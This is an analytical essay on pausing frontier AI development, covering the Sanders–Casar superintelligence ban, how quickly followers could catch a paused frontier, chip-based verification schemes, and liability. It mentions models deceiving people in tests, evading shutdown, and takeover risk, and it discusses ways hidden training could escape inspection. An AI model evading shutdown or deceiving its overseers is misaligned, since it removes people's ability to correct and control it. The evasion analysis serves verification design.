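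The objection is weakest for future models. In the LessWrong post *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, danielms (2026) argues that governments could stop frontier development without banning open weights, because researching and training more powerful systems takes so much compute. The writer works for a company that serves open-weight models and so has an interest in avoiding a ban, but the point about compute still holds. People can retrain or distil Kimi K3, but building a new frontier model still takes a large cluster.

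The short lag does not change this, because the developers close behind the leaders also train on large clusters, many of them with American chips. A limit on very large training runs could therefore apply to both groups if their governments agreed to enforce it.

An imperfect rule of this kind can still be worth having if it hinders the right people. Just Security argues that chip controls can slow and complicate a rival's progress but can no longer determine who leads in AI. The encryption controls mostly hindered law-abiding customers, as a ban on downloading open models would. A rule on the largest clusters would apply to a few rich companies that cannot easily hide them.

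Whether rivals would accept such a rule depends on what they think they would lose, and the chemical weapons precedent is only a limited guide to that. Nerve agents had little commercial value, and modern armies by then saw them as a nuisance to store and an unreliable way to win. American chemical companies supported the treaty because it didn't interfere with their ordinary business and they didn't want their products associated with poison gas. The United States and the Soviet Union had already agreed in 1990 to stop making chemical weapons and to destroy most of their stocks.

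AI developers are in nearly the opposite position. The models that might help an attacker are often the ones that customers pay for, and governments want them for their own armies and spies. China's proposed export controls suggest that the Chinese government also sees reasons to hold some technology back. AI resembles encryption much more than nerve gas in its commercial value, and companies that needed encryption to sell things online helped end the export controls on it.

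## The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act and the case for a pause

On 23 September 2026 Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, introduced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. It would also pause the development of advanced models until a new federal department had written rules for them. A pause would apply to new training runs, for which developers still need large amounts of compute, and would not require anyone to recall published weights. Critics usually object that a pause would bind American companies while foreign competitors, only a few months behind, carried on.

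### What the bill would do

Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the pause would start at once and cover systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more. It would end when the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department.

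The threshold of 10²⁵ operations is low by current standards. It is about half of GPT-4's estimated training compute and a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. At 40 per cent utilisation, 10,000 H100s could reach it in about a month, and renting them at $2 per chip-hour would cost roughly $14 million. The pause would therefore apply to many more developers than the handful at the frontier.

The length of the pause would depend on how quickly the government could build a department, and new regulators can be slow to start. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, the bureau opened a year later, and its main mortgage rules took effect in January 2014. "Fully staffed" is also an odd condition, since few departments ever fill every post. A president who favored the pause could prolong it by leaving posts empty.

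Once the department was running, developers would have to submit plans before starting work on a model and get approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Officials would monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycle and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as evading a shutdown command. They would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, a requirement that assumes someone detects it before it is copied or acts.

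Individuals who broke the ban or the pause would face up to 20 years in prison. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, compare this with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) explains as forced dissolution and the loss of the company's charter. The prison terms may be the more useful threat, because a frontier training run needs many employees, any of whom could refuse to take part or report it. Some already have doubts about their work. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* reports that current employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill.

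The bill would also make it American policy to prevent superintelligence everywhere, through treaties, coordination with allies and export controls. The new department would work with the State Department on international agreements.

Sanders and Casar want governments to stop AI development now, but others who want to slow it have asked for less. In the summer of 2026, thousands of AI company employees signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which asked Washington to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a year or two of extra time.

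Congress is unlikely to pass the bill soon. The Associated Press, in the Los Angeles Times, saw little chance of it passing a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, the sponsors wanted Democrats to make it a priority if they won both chambers in November's midterm elections. But the new members take their seats only when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not become law by then lapses, so Sanders and Casar will almost certainly have to reintroduce theirs. President Trump could then veto it, and he told the United Nations in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence". The bill may matter more as a test for the next presidential election. Wu (2026), in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*, reports that progressives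 want potential Democratic candidates to take it up.

### What counts as superintelligence

Sanders and Casar changed their definition of superintelligence within three weeks. Their summary of 3 September covered AI that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra the same day, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Under that definition, a prosecutor could have argued that superintelligence had already been released. The 23 September version, in the press release reprinted as Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers only AI that exceeds human performance across most domains.

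This is better but still vague. A model may beat the average adult at most tasks long before it beats the best specialist in each, and the published definition leaves unclear which comparison counts. A developer would need to know before training whether a system would be covered, because the ban applies to building it as well as releasing it. American courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, and defendants facing 20 years in prison would argue that this one is too vague.

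AI would also count as superintelligence if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government. Nobody can safely test for that directly, so the bill lists "precursor characteristics". Roll Call's examples are the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. Roll Call describes systems with these characteristics as banned, whereas Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign. The difference matters because existing models already deceive people in some tests, and an outright ban might cover products that millions of people use.

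Casar says the bill also targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more advanced versions of themselves without human input. A rule against that would be hard to apply in borderline cases, because programmers already use AI to write code for new models and a company could keep a few people nominally in charge.

The temporary pause is much easier to enforce than the permanent ban. A developer can estimate before a training run starts how many operations it will take, and an inspector can check that estimate against the chips and electricity the run uses. Nobody can calculate in advance whether a model will surpass most human abilities.

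### The argument from diffusion

The case against an American pause usually runs as follows:

1. Developers in other countries are only a few months behind the American leaders.
2. An American pause binds only the developers whom American law can reach.
3. The others will carry on, and will soon match and then pass the stopped American models.
4. The United States would therefore give away its lead, and the world would get dangerous AI only slightly later.

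According to the Los Angeles Times, a central argument against sweeping restrictions is that China might continue alone. Trump's version is that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". *The Perils of Pausing AI*, a Washington Free Beacon opinion piece about Sanders's earlier proposals, argues that a pause would be unilateral disarmament by a country already under cyberattack and would let other countries surpass America's leading companies. Casar acknowledges that some people, including in the industry, object to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. He points out that other industries do not set safety limits according to their own tolerance for risk, which is a good reason for regulation but does not answer the argument about China.

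The Free Beacon piece also questions the nuclear precedent. Four more countries have acquired the bomb since the NPT, and the piece credits American protection, rather than the treaty, for the restraint of most allies. But four countries in over half a century is far fewer than Kennedy feared, and the success of alliances suggests that the United States can influence what other countries build.

American law also has some influence over AI developers abroad, which weakens the second premise. It cannot order Moonshot to stop training, but it can make chips harder to get. A training run of 10²⁵ operations would take over a year on the roughly 750 H100s that a Chinese company may now rent at one site without a licence. Chinese developers also have smuggled chips, domestic chips and chips they bought legally, so chip controls would slow them but not stop them. A pause might also make the controls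 harder to maintain, because Nvidia would have a stronger reason to press for sales to China if American companies bought fewer chips for training.

### How fast followers could catch a stopped frontier

The first premise is roughly correct, since open-weight models trail the frontier by about four months on general tests. But followers reach each level after the leaders have shown it is possible, and often after studying the leaders' methods and outputs. The gap is therefore a poor guide to how fast followers would progress without leaders to follow.

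Distillation is the clearest example. Under the bill, American companies could presumably keep selling their existing models, so followers could still train on those models' answers and get close to the paused frontier. With no stronger model to learn from, they would then need their own training signals to go further, for example from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. DeepSeek showed with R1 that Chinese developers can do this, so a pause would remove some of the help they have now, but not all of it.

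Passing the leaders would also take compute, and few developers have enough. Against this, rising algorithmic efficiency lets a follower do more with what it has. If leader and follower start with equally good methods, the leader stops, and the follower's compute stays constant, then

*years to match = ln(leader's compute ÷ follower's compute) ÷ ln(yearly efficiency gain)*

With a tenth of the leader's compute and efficiency rising sixfold a year, this gives ln 10 ÷ ln 6, or about 1.3 years. The table uses the range of efficiency estimates from GPT-4's history.

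| Efficiency gain per year | Years to match with 1/10 of the compute | With 1/50 | With 1/100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 2.1 | 3.6 | 4.2 |
| 6× | 1.3 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 10× | 1.0 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 60× | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

The 60-fold rate includes the benefits of distillation, so it may apply to a follower matching the leaders but not to one trying to pass them. Even the sixfold rate may be too high during a pause, because the leaders' own researchers presumably produce a good part of the gains. The bill would not stop their research entirely, since experiments below 10²⁵ operations could continue, and any results they published would help followers too. However, a follower that also doubled its compute every year would turn a sixfold annual gain into a twelvefold one and catch up in about 11 months.

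The measured lag suggests a faster catch-up. On Ho and colleagues' capability scale, the frontier has risen by about 0.55 points a year, so a four-month lag equals about 0.18 points. Better methods alone add about 0.3 points a year. A follower with constant compute would therefore need a little over seven months to reach the stopped frontier, or between four months and nearly two years over the plausible range for better methods of 0.1 to 0.5 points a year.

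The two calculations differ because followers are closer than their compute would suggest. On the same scale, a tenfold disadvantage in compute should produce a lag of about eight months, twice what Epoch AI measures. Followers may have more chips than outsiders think, their scores may overstate their abilities, or they may be borrowing heavily from the leaders. During a pause, extra chips would help a follower overtake the stopped leaders, but borrowing would not, and a follower with inflated scores would be further behind than it appears.

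If a follower's compute stayed constant and its methods improved at the central rate, a one-year American pause would leave it between two months behind the United States and two or three months ahead, measured in months of progress at the frontier's usual pace. After a two-year pause, it would be four to nine months ahead. Amodei's year or two is therefore about the longest the American lead could last. If the United States pauses alone, the third premise looks too pessimistic for a pause of a few months and about right for one of two years.

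### What a pause would cost and what it would buy

The United States could lose its lead in models during a pause and still lead in chips. When the pause ended, American companies could apply the latest methods to larger clusters and might regain the lead in models within a training run or two. They would be worse off if they had also stopped building data centres, which Sanders proposed separately in March 2026. U.S. Senate's *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026) would halt construction until Congress passed a law protecting the public from AI's dangers. According to the Washington Free Beacon, the bill would also restrict related exports, which would slow followers who depend on American hardware too.

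The lead could be much harder to regain if a follower were the first to build AI that can do AI research without people, because the follower's advantage might grow while the Americans were still restarting. Casar wants to halt the development of this ability. People who think it is near have the strongest reasons both to stop the race and to fear losing it.

The last premise also includes the claim that a pause would gain little time. Suppose a dangerous level of ability lies one year ahead of today's frontier, or 0.55 points on the same scale. If American developers stopped and followers kept up their present pace without them, the followers would reach that level in 16 months, only four months later than without a pause. If followers had to rely on better methods with constant compute, they would need about two and a half years, a gain of roughly 18 months. In both cases, the American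 pause would have to last the whole time, and the first developer to reach the dangerous level would be foreign.

Opponents of a pause are therefore wrong to assume that a short lag means a short delay, but they are right that someone else might build the dangerous system first. How bad that would be depends on which danger one fears. Someone who expects any superintelligence to escape control has little reason to care which country builds it, and would welcome a delay, short or long. But a delay would require someone who mainly fears Chinese dominance to give up the lead over China that they most want to keep.

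### Misuse and takeover

A pause would barely affect criminals who already have an open-weight model. The Free Beacon piece cites an attack in which Chinese hackers used a program built on such models against Taiwanese government websites, and takes it as evidence that a pause comes too late, which is true for weapons of that kind. Abilities that only closed models have would also keep spreading, because developers behind the leaders would still be working towards the level at which the leaders stopped. Once Anthropic had trained Claude Mythos, a pause on training could not have kept its skills scarce.

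A pause would, however, give defenders such as hospitals and water companies time to repair old systems before more capable models arrived. On the central estimates above, they would have roughly seven months to a year or more after an American pause began before anyone passed the present frontier, compared with about 16 weeks between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the planned release of Kimi K3's weights. But they would also have to do without the better defensive tools that new models might provide. Staged release achieves part of the same aim while giving up much less, so misuse alone is a weak reason to stop all frontier training.

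The case for a pause is stronger when the risk is takeover, because that danger begins with the most capable systems, often before anyone releases them. As danielms argues on LessWrong, governments can stop frontier development without banning open weights, so advocates of a pause do not have to win the argument about open weights first. This is convincing for the next year or two, but developers behind the frontier need less compute each year to reach the level of capability at which the leaders stopped.

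Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, also expects the six-month lead of closed models to limit the takeover threat from open ones. If developers had learned to align closed models, meaning to make them reliably pursue the goals people intend, those models could help prepare for a dangerous open one. He adds that nobody knows how to do this yet. His argument depends on closed models staying ahead, and a long American pause would end their lead. The most capable model might then be an open-weight one that nobody could switch off. People who fear takeover therefore have a particular reason to want a pause that also covers the developers who are behind.

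A delay also has to be used for something, such as research on how to align and contain existing models. The new department could turn the findings into tests. A foreign developer could ignore those tests if only the United States paused, but if several governments paused together, they could require developers to pass them before resuming.

### A pause by one country or by two

An agreement between the United States and China would affect the case for a pause more than refining the calculations would, because the closest followers would also stop and no developer outside the agreement would have comparable compute. A developer in a third country with a hundredth of the leaders' compute would need about 2.6 years to match them if efficiency rose sixfold a year, and the two governments could agree not to sell it more chips. Inspectors would have roughly as long to find a secret project of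 that size, but only about 13 months if efficiency rose 60-fold a year.

Even a joint pause would become less effective over time if its compute threshold stayed fixed. The largest training run of 2025 used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, fifty times the threshold in Sanders and Casar's bill. With efficiency rising sixfold a year, a developer could match that run's results after 2.2 years without crossing the threshold. With a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, the figure in both the FRONTIER Act and China's proposed export rules, matching it would take about 11 months. A higher threshold therefore restricts fewer companies but becomes ineffective sooner, and a pause of more than a year or two would need a threshold that fell on a schedule.

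The two governments might not be able to agree on a pause. Sanders compares the task to the nuclear negotiations between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev. Their 1987 treaty eliminated a class of missiles that both countries had and that inspectors could count. A joint pause on AI would freeze the two sides in unequal positions, with the United States ahead in models and much further ahead in chips. Beijing might well refuse, or ask for access to American chips in return. This gives Washington a reason to negotiate while it still has a lead that it can offer to freeze, but Trump says he intends to keep the lead and told the United Nations that he opposes any "globalist scheme to control" AI.

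Some politicians and campaigners want to start with the agreement. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called in September for a deal with China on basic inspections and safety standards. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, an American advocacy group, praised Sanders and Casar but did not endorse their ban, and favours "a more measured approach". Roll Call notes that he had earlier urged Trump and Xi Jinping to reach an enforceable and verifiable deal.

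Sanders and Casar would pause first and negotiate afterwards. Congress could instead legislate a pause that takes effect only when China adopts an equivalent one. American companies would then keep their lead if the talks failed, though each government might wait for the other. The United States could also begin with a short pause and extend it only if China joined. On the estimates above, a three-month pause would use up only part of the present American lead, and it would give Beijing some evidence that Washington was serious.

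Nuclear testing is a mixed precedent for that approach. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union informally stopped testing in late 1958, but the arrangement collapsed when the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961. In June 1963 Kennedy announced that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not, and within two months the three governments signed a treaty banning such tests. Each side could reliably detect an atmospheric explosion from far away, by its fallout among other signs. A training run produces no fallout, so a government that paused first would need some other way to tell whether its rival had done the same.

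## Verifying a pause through chips

If the United States and China both paused, each would want to check that the other had stopped. Frontier training takes so many specialised chips that inspectors could begin by counting them. In late 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft agreement that would leave AI chips in use and station inspectors beside them. In October 2026, more than two dozen academics proposed a "hardwired" pause, in which factories would switch from making chips that can train models to making chips that can only run them.

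### The draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a halt that could last for decades, until researchers know how to build superintelligence safely. The agreement would be governed by a council that at first consists of the United States and China, each with a veto.

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
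|---|---|
| New training run above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Permitted training above 10²² FLOP | Needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and may use only approved methods |
| Training below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Cluster of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent | Must be in a registered and monitored facility |

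These limits are very strict. DeepSeek-V3 took about three times as much compute as the ban on new training would allow. The cluster limit would affect few individuals, since sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. But that limit is about a fiftieth of what a Chinese company may now rent at one site without a US licence.

Governments would have 120 days to find every larger cluster, move it to a declared facility and register its chips. Owners could keep their chips and go on running existing models. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre and count a broken chip as working until they had certified its destruction, much as nuclear inspectors account for plutonium.

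Scher and colleagues expect a deal between only the United States and China to last a couple of years before the next developer catches up, so they want nearly every country to join. Members could buy AI chips from one another, while non-members generally could not. A country that carried on despite the pause would face sanctions, then sabotage or military strikes on its data centres, even if it had never signed.

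### Chips that only run models

Running a model, or inference, means passing a question through fixed weights to produce an answer. Training also requires working backwards from each error to calculate how the weights should change, then storing the new weights. Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* explains that the chips in a training run have to share their results before the next step can begin, so developers link tens of thousands of them into one system. Inference needs fast memory, but a much smaller group of chips can answer a question on its own. Today's leading chips do both jobs well, so a data centre's owner can switch from serving customers to training a new model.

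An inference-only chip would restrict the operations that training needs. Wesley Holliday, a philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley, who co-wrote the proposal, told Nautilus that such chips could also be limited to approved models. In the most drastic version, the manufacturer fixes one model's weights permanently in the silicon. The Toronto company Taalas has already done this with Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with only 8 billion parameters, and claims its chip is many times faster than Nvidia's H200, according to AI Central's *Hardwired*. At the same density, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would take about 350 chips.

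Few customers want a chip tied to one model when a better model appears every few months. Holliday, the statistician William Fithian and the economist Barry Eichengreen point out in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* that a pause would remove that objection. But if someone found a dangerous fault in a hardwired model, the developer could not retrain it on the chip. The three writers acknowledge that companies with approved models might also become privileged monopolists.

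Chipmakers would stop producing training chips at the start, and owners would give up their existing ones as replacements became available. Until then, governments would have to register the old chips and verify that nobody was training with them. The authors envisage a term of about ten years. They assume that the United States and China both want to pause but do not trust each other, and they hope other states would join. The countries that supply chipmakers would also matter, especially the Netherlands, where ASML is based, and Germany, where Zeiss makes the mirrors for ASML's lithography machines. Fithian thinks controls on such suppliers could slow a superpower that refused to pause, but that forcing it to pause would be much harder than reaching an agreement.

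The main advantage of a hardwired pause over MIRI's draft is a longer breakout time, the time a country would need to build a forbidden system after deciding to break the agreement. Under the draft, a country that expelled the inspectors would still have its chips. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 100,000 H100s could match the largest training run of 2025 in about two months, and a million could do it in six days. They accept this risk so that people can keep using existing AI, though they estimate that scrapping the chips and the factories might lengthen the breakout time to a decade or more. A hardwired pause would allow much of the same use, but a country that cheated would have to manufacture new chips. The breakout time would lengthen only after the old chips were gone, which could take years.

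### How inspectors would detect a breach

Fithian estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. A project of that size would be hard to hide, but a few chips in an office would be almost impossible to find. Scher and colleagues describe how detection changes with cluster size. Their training times assume 8-bit arithmetic at half the chips' peak speed.

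| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | When authorities could expect to have registered it | Use of satellites to foreign inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 | High |
| 10,000 | 1 day | Day 1 | High |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Some |
| 100 | 4 months | Day 100 | None |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | None |
| 1 | 32 years | Never | None |

The timetable in the table does not quite fit the draft's deadline, because governments would have only 120 days to register clusters they might not find until the second year.

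Satellites can detect a large data centre's heat and power lines. A government might disguise a data centre as an aluminium smelter, which uses a similar amount of electricity, but inspectors could visit the smelters.

**Supply records.** Manufacturers know whom they sold to, and those customers keep their own records. Fithian adds that American businesses report expensive computers to the tax authorities because they would otherwise lose large deductions. Records are most reliable for chips not yet made. According to *The Closing Window*, tracking new production is much easier than finding chips already sold. The LessWrong post *we need a hardware moratorium now* goes further, arguing that data centres, unlike chip factories, are easy to hide. That seems too pessimistic about the largest data centres but fair about small ones.

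**On-site checks.** Cameras and seals can show whether anyone has moved a chip, while meters on the power supply and network give clues to what it is doing. Inspectors could also require slow connections between groups of chips, since training with current methods needs much faster ones than inference does. In a more direct test, an operator would declare all the work its chips had done, and inspectors would rerun a random sample to see whether the results matched. If a share *f* of the declared work is false and inspectors rerun *n* pieces,

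*chance of catching the operator = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ*

Checking 29 declarations gives a 95 per cent chance of finding a false one if 10 per cent are false, but if only 1 per cent are false, the same chance requires checking about 300. A secret frontier training run would need a large share of a data centre's capacity, so a modest sample might be enough to detect it. Sampling declarations cannot detect undeclared chips.

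**Intelligence.** Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to keep using their own satellites and spies, and to offer asylum to whistleblowers. If 500 people know about a secret project and each independently has a 0.5 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 92 per cent. In practice, their decisions are not independent, because a government can choose loyal staff and frighten the rest. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, yet Western governments had little proof of it until 1989.

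Any member could ask for a challenge inspection of a suspicious site, and the host would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours of the council's approval. But the council decides by consensus, so China or the United States could veto an inspection on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it. An AI agreement would need a similar rule, because the two countries with a veto are the ones that most need inspecting.

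Published weights can also reveal which chips a developer used. Financial Express' *Nvidia's export-restricted chips, China's AI rise* reports that a nonprofit called Unemployment Labs examined six Chinese open-weight models and found traces of the random numbers used to start their training. It matched these traces to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars companies from exporting to China. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. It identifies the type of chip but not its location, and Chinese companies could rent advanced chips abroad until November. It also would not detect a secret project, which would not publish its weights.

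### What could escape

The cluster limit in MIRI's draft works better against new models than against further training of existing ones. Sixteen H100s would need two years to reach the cap on new training, but only about 73 days to reach the lower cap on further training. In a year, they could do five times as much further training as the cap allows without appearing on a register. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using models whose weights are already public, and hope only to prevent large modifications.

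A developer might also combine many small clusters over the internet, which is called distributed training. The draft counts linked chips as one cluster wherever they are, but there would be no large building to spot in satellite images. Slow connections currently make this kind of training inefficient. If researchers solved that problem, limits on connection speed inside monitored data centres would also become less useful.

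The most serious gap is probably the chips that governments have already lost track of. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that smuggled chips make up about a fifth of China's AI computing supply, according to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. Gathering the smuggled chips in one place would make them visible from above, and scattering them would slow training, but a census should still include them. China would have similar doubts about American military and intelligence data centres. The draft would allow fewer foreign inspectors at such sensitive sites, although a government that wanted to cheat would probably do so at one of them.

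A hardwired pause has the same gaps while the old chips survive. Another might open later, because the proposal would allow "scientific preserves", internationally governed sites where researchers could still use training chips for declared work. Neither design stops existing models from helping people write better training algorithms, because that help requires only inference.

### Why a fixed cap needs limits on research

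Better algorithms reduce the number of chips a cheat would have to hide at the same rate as they reduce the compute needed for a fixed capability. On Fithian's figures, Astra's training was equivalent to about 42,000 chips running for a year. The table shows how many chips of the same type a secret project would need to get the equivalent of ten times that compute in a year.

| Efficiency gain per year | At the start | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
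|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 420,000 | 190,000 | 55,000 | 7,300 |
| 3× | 420,000 | 47,000 | 1,700 | 7 |
| 6× | 420,000 | 12,000 | 54 | less than 1 |

The lowest numbers are probably too low, because better algorithms seem to help small training runs less than large ones. Even so, a ten-year pause looks verifiable only if algorithmic progress slows to roughly the rate in the first row. A pause would slow it somewhat, since researchers test new methods by training models. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday say a pause could last a decade or more, depending on how fast training efficiency improves, and that violations could become easier to hide as efficiency improves.

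Governments could respond by lowering the cap. At the threefold rate Scher and colleagues use, the limit would have to fall from 16 H100s to one within about two and a half years. The cap would then reach ordinary home computers, and Scher and colleagues say that monitoring those would be morally undesirable whether or not it worked. A sudden discovery could also leave governments no time to lower the cap. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer design alone cut the compute needed for a given result about sevenfold.

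The draft would therefore restrict the research itself, including work on better ways to train general-purpose models, methods of distributed training, and the design of more efficient AI chips. Members could not fund, teach or publish prohibited work. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track their job changes and place auditors in some organisations. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) more cautiously states that limits on algorithmic progress may be necessary, depending on how capable AI has become.

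Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea". They think the restrictions would burden few people, because they estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and many of them work on methods with several uses. A more efficient way to train a protein model might also make language models cheaper. The draft permits research on particular applications, such as medicine, but an official would have to decide when a result had become too general. A university that wanted to test an unapproved method using more computation than 16 H100s can do in about a week would first have to get the method added to the approved list.

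American courts might not allow a ban on publication. Since 1946, the United States has treated some nuclear weapons information as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on whether doing so was constitutional. Bernstein's challenge to the encryption rules suggests that AI researchers would also have a serious argument against a ban.

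A research ban would also be hard to verify, because a few people can work on an idea in secret with ordinary computers. The ban could more credibly slow progress, by cutting off funding, jobs and publication, than stop it. Even with the ban, governments would need to lower the cap from time to time, and a pause could not last indefinitely.

### How much certainty is enough

Arms-control negotiators have rarely expected to detect every violation. Paul Nitze, a senior American negotiator, told the Senate in 1988 that verification was effective if the United States could detect a militarily significant violation in time to deny the other side any benefit from it. For a pause in AI training, this means that

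*time to detect + time to respond < time to complete the forbidden training*

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) applies a similar test to AI, arguing that an agreement holds only while each country still has time to answer a secret advance by the other. By this standard, inspectors do not need to find every chip. They could tolerate a hidden cluster that needed ten years to produce something dangerous if they were likely to find it within two.

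The Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, which broke the 1972 treaty on missile defence, is an encouraging precedent because American satellites found it in 1983, before it was finished, and the Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989. A violation that takes years to build gives the other side time to react. Training on chips that a country already has could take only weeks, so MIRI's draft would need a much faster response than the later years of a hardwired pause would. The draft gives an accused country up to 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to explain itself. That is fast by diplomatic standards, and it is adequate for a training run that takes months but not for one that takes six days.

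Detection is also useless without a response. In his 1961 essay "After Detection—What?", the strategist Fred Iklé warned that a government might find a violation and do nothing about it. The United States and China are unlikely to bomb each other's data centres, because both have nuclear weapons. Resuming training would be a more credible response, but a country can do that only if it has kept the chips and staff it needs. This is one advantage of MIRI's draft over scrapping the hardware. Limits on research weaken this response. *Agreements Have a Clock* finds that cutting the lagging country's own research lengthens the time it needs to catch up.

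Scher and colleagues fear that a single superintelligence could kill everyone, so they have good reason to demand more certainty than Nitze did. However, demanding too much can prevent any agreement. In 1963 the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on underground nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. They settled for banning the tests they could detect without inspections, and underground testing continued for decades. An AI agreement could likewise start with clusters of 10,000 chips or more, which satellites can find, and leave the 16-chip limit for later. This agreement would not last as long, but the two governments could begin without searching offices and universities.

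A simpler temporary rule would ban all training on large clusters. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests, as a stopgap, requiring American companies to use all their compute for inference. Inspectors would not have to judge whether a particular training run was allowed, but companies would have to stop harmless runs too.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

By December 2026 neither the US nor the Chinese government had publicly accepted a limit on training, and Nautilus reports that both have so far refused to slow AI through regulation. But in 2024 they agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans should also be involved in military decisions that use AI. Neither commitment requires anyone to count chips or inspect a data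 centre.

The staged plan that accompanies MIRI's draft puts declarations like these in its first stage. In the second, the two governments would confidentially exchange the locations and capacities of their data centres each year and give notice of very large training runs. Washington and Moscow agreed in 1988 to notify each other of long-range missile launches, while both were still building such missiles. Notice of training runs would be a similarly modest request, and it would let each side check the other's statements against its own intelligence before either had to stop anything.

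The American rule on overseas data centres has changed the conditions for any talks. A Shanghai investor quoted in The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* (2026) describes the combined effect of the chip rules and the measures against distillation as a short-term "total lockdown". Washington could offer to ease these restrictions in return for inspections. But the restrictions also give Beijing more reason to build its own supply chain, and Alibaba says it is already training its next Qwen models on its own chips. Chinese manufacturers are still far from that goal. Hindustan Times reports that only a fifth of the high-bandwidth memory from CXMT, a leading Chinese producer, is usable. If they succeed, pressure on ASML and other foreign suppliers will have less effect, and any pause will depend on inspectors inside Chinese factories.

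Both governments can develop the inspection methods before they agree on a pause. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines checks on where exported chips are, who uses them and what they compute. Avellar and Grunewald think the United States could introduce all three within about a year. A pause would depend most on checking what the chips compute. Chinese inspectors would have to trust the method too, so American and Chinese engineers would need to test it together, perhaps at one data centre in each country.

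## Liability for harm done by AI

Liability is the legal duty to compensate people for harm. To enforce it, an injured person has to show the harm and the defendant's responsibility for it, and the defendant must have money that a court can reach. Enforcement does not depend on inspectors who can find chips, as a pause does, or on a developer willing to wait, as staged release does. The amount of compute that went into the model is also irrelevant, so a liability rule does not become outdated as algorithms improve. Injured people have their own reasons to look for a breach. But as models spread, more of those who cause harm will be anonymous, abroad or poor, and the right to sue them is of little use.

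### Negligence, strict liability and defective products

Most claims for accidental harm rest on negligence. The claimant must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused the harm. Under California's general rule, people are responsible for injuries caused by their "want of ordinary care or skill" (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *SB 813 (McNerney)*, 2025). A developer that tested its model as thoroughly as any sensible competitor would may therefore owe no damages when the model hurts someone.

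Under strict liability, people have to pay for the injuries their activity causes, however careful they were. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives two traditional examples, blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. American courts reserve this rule for "abnormally dangerous" activities, which are uncommon and create large risks even when people do them carefully.

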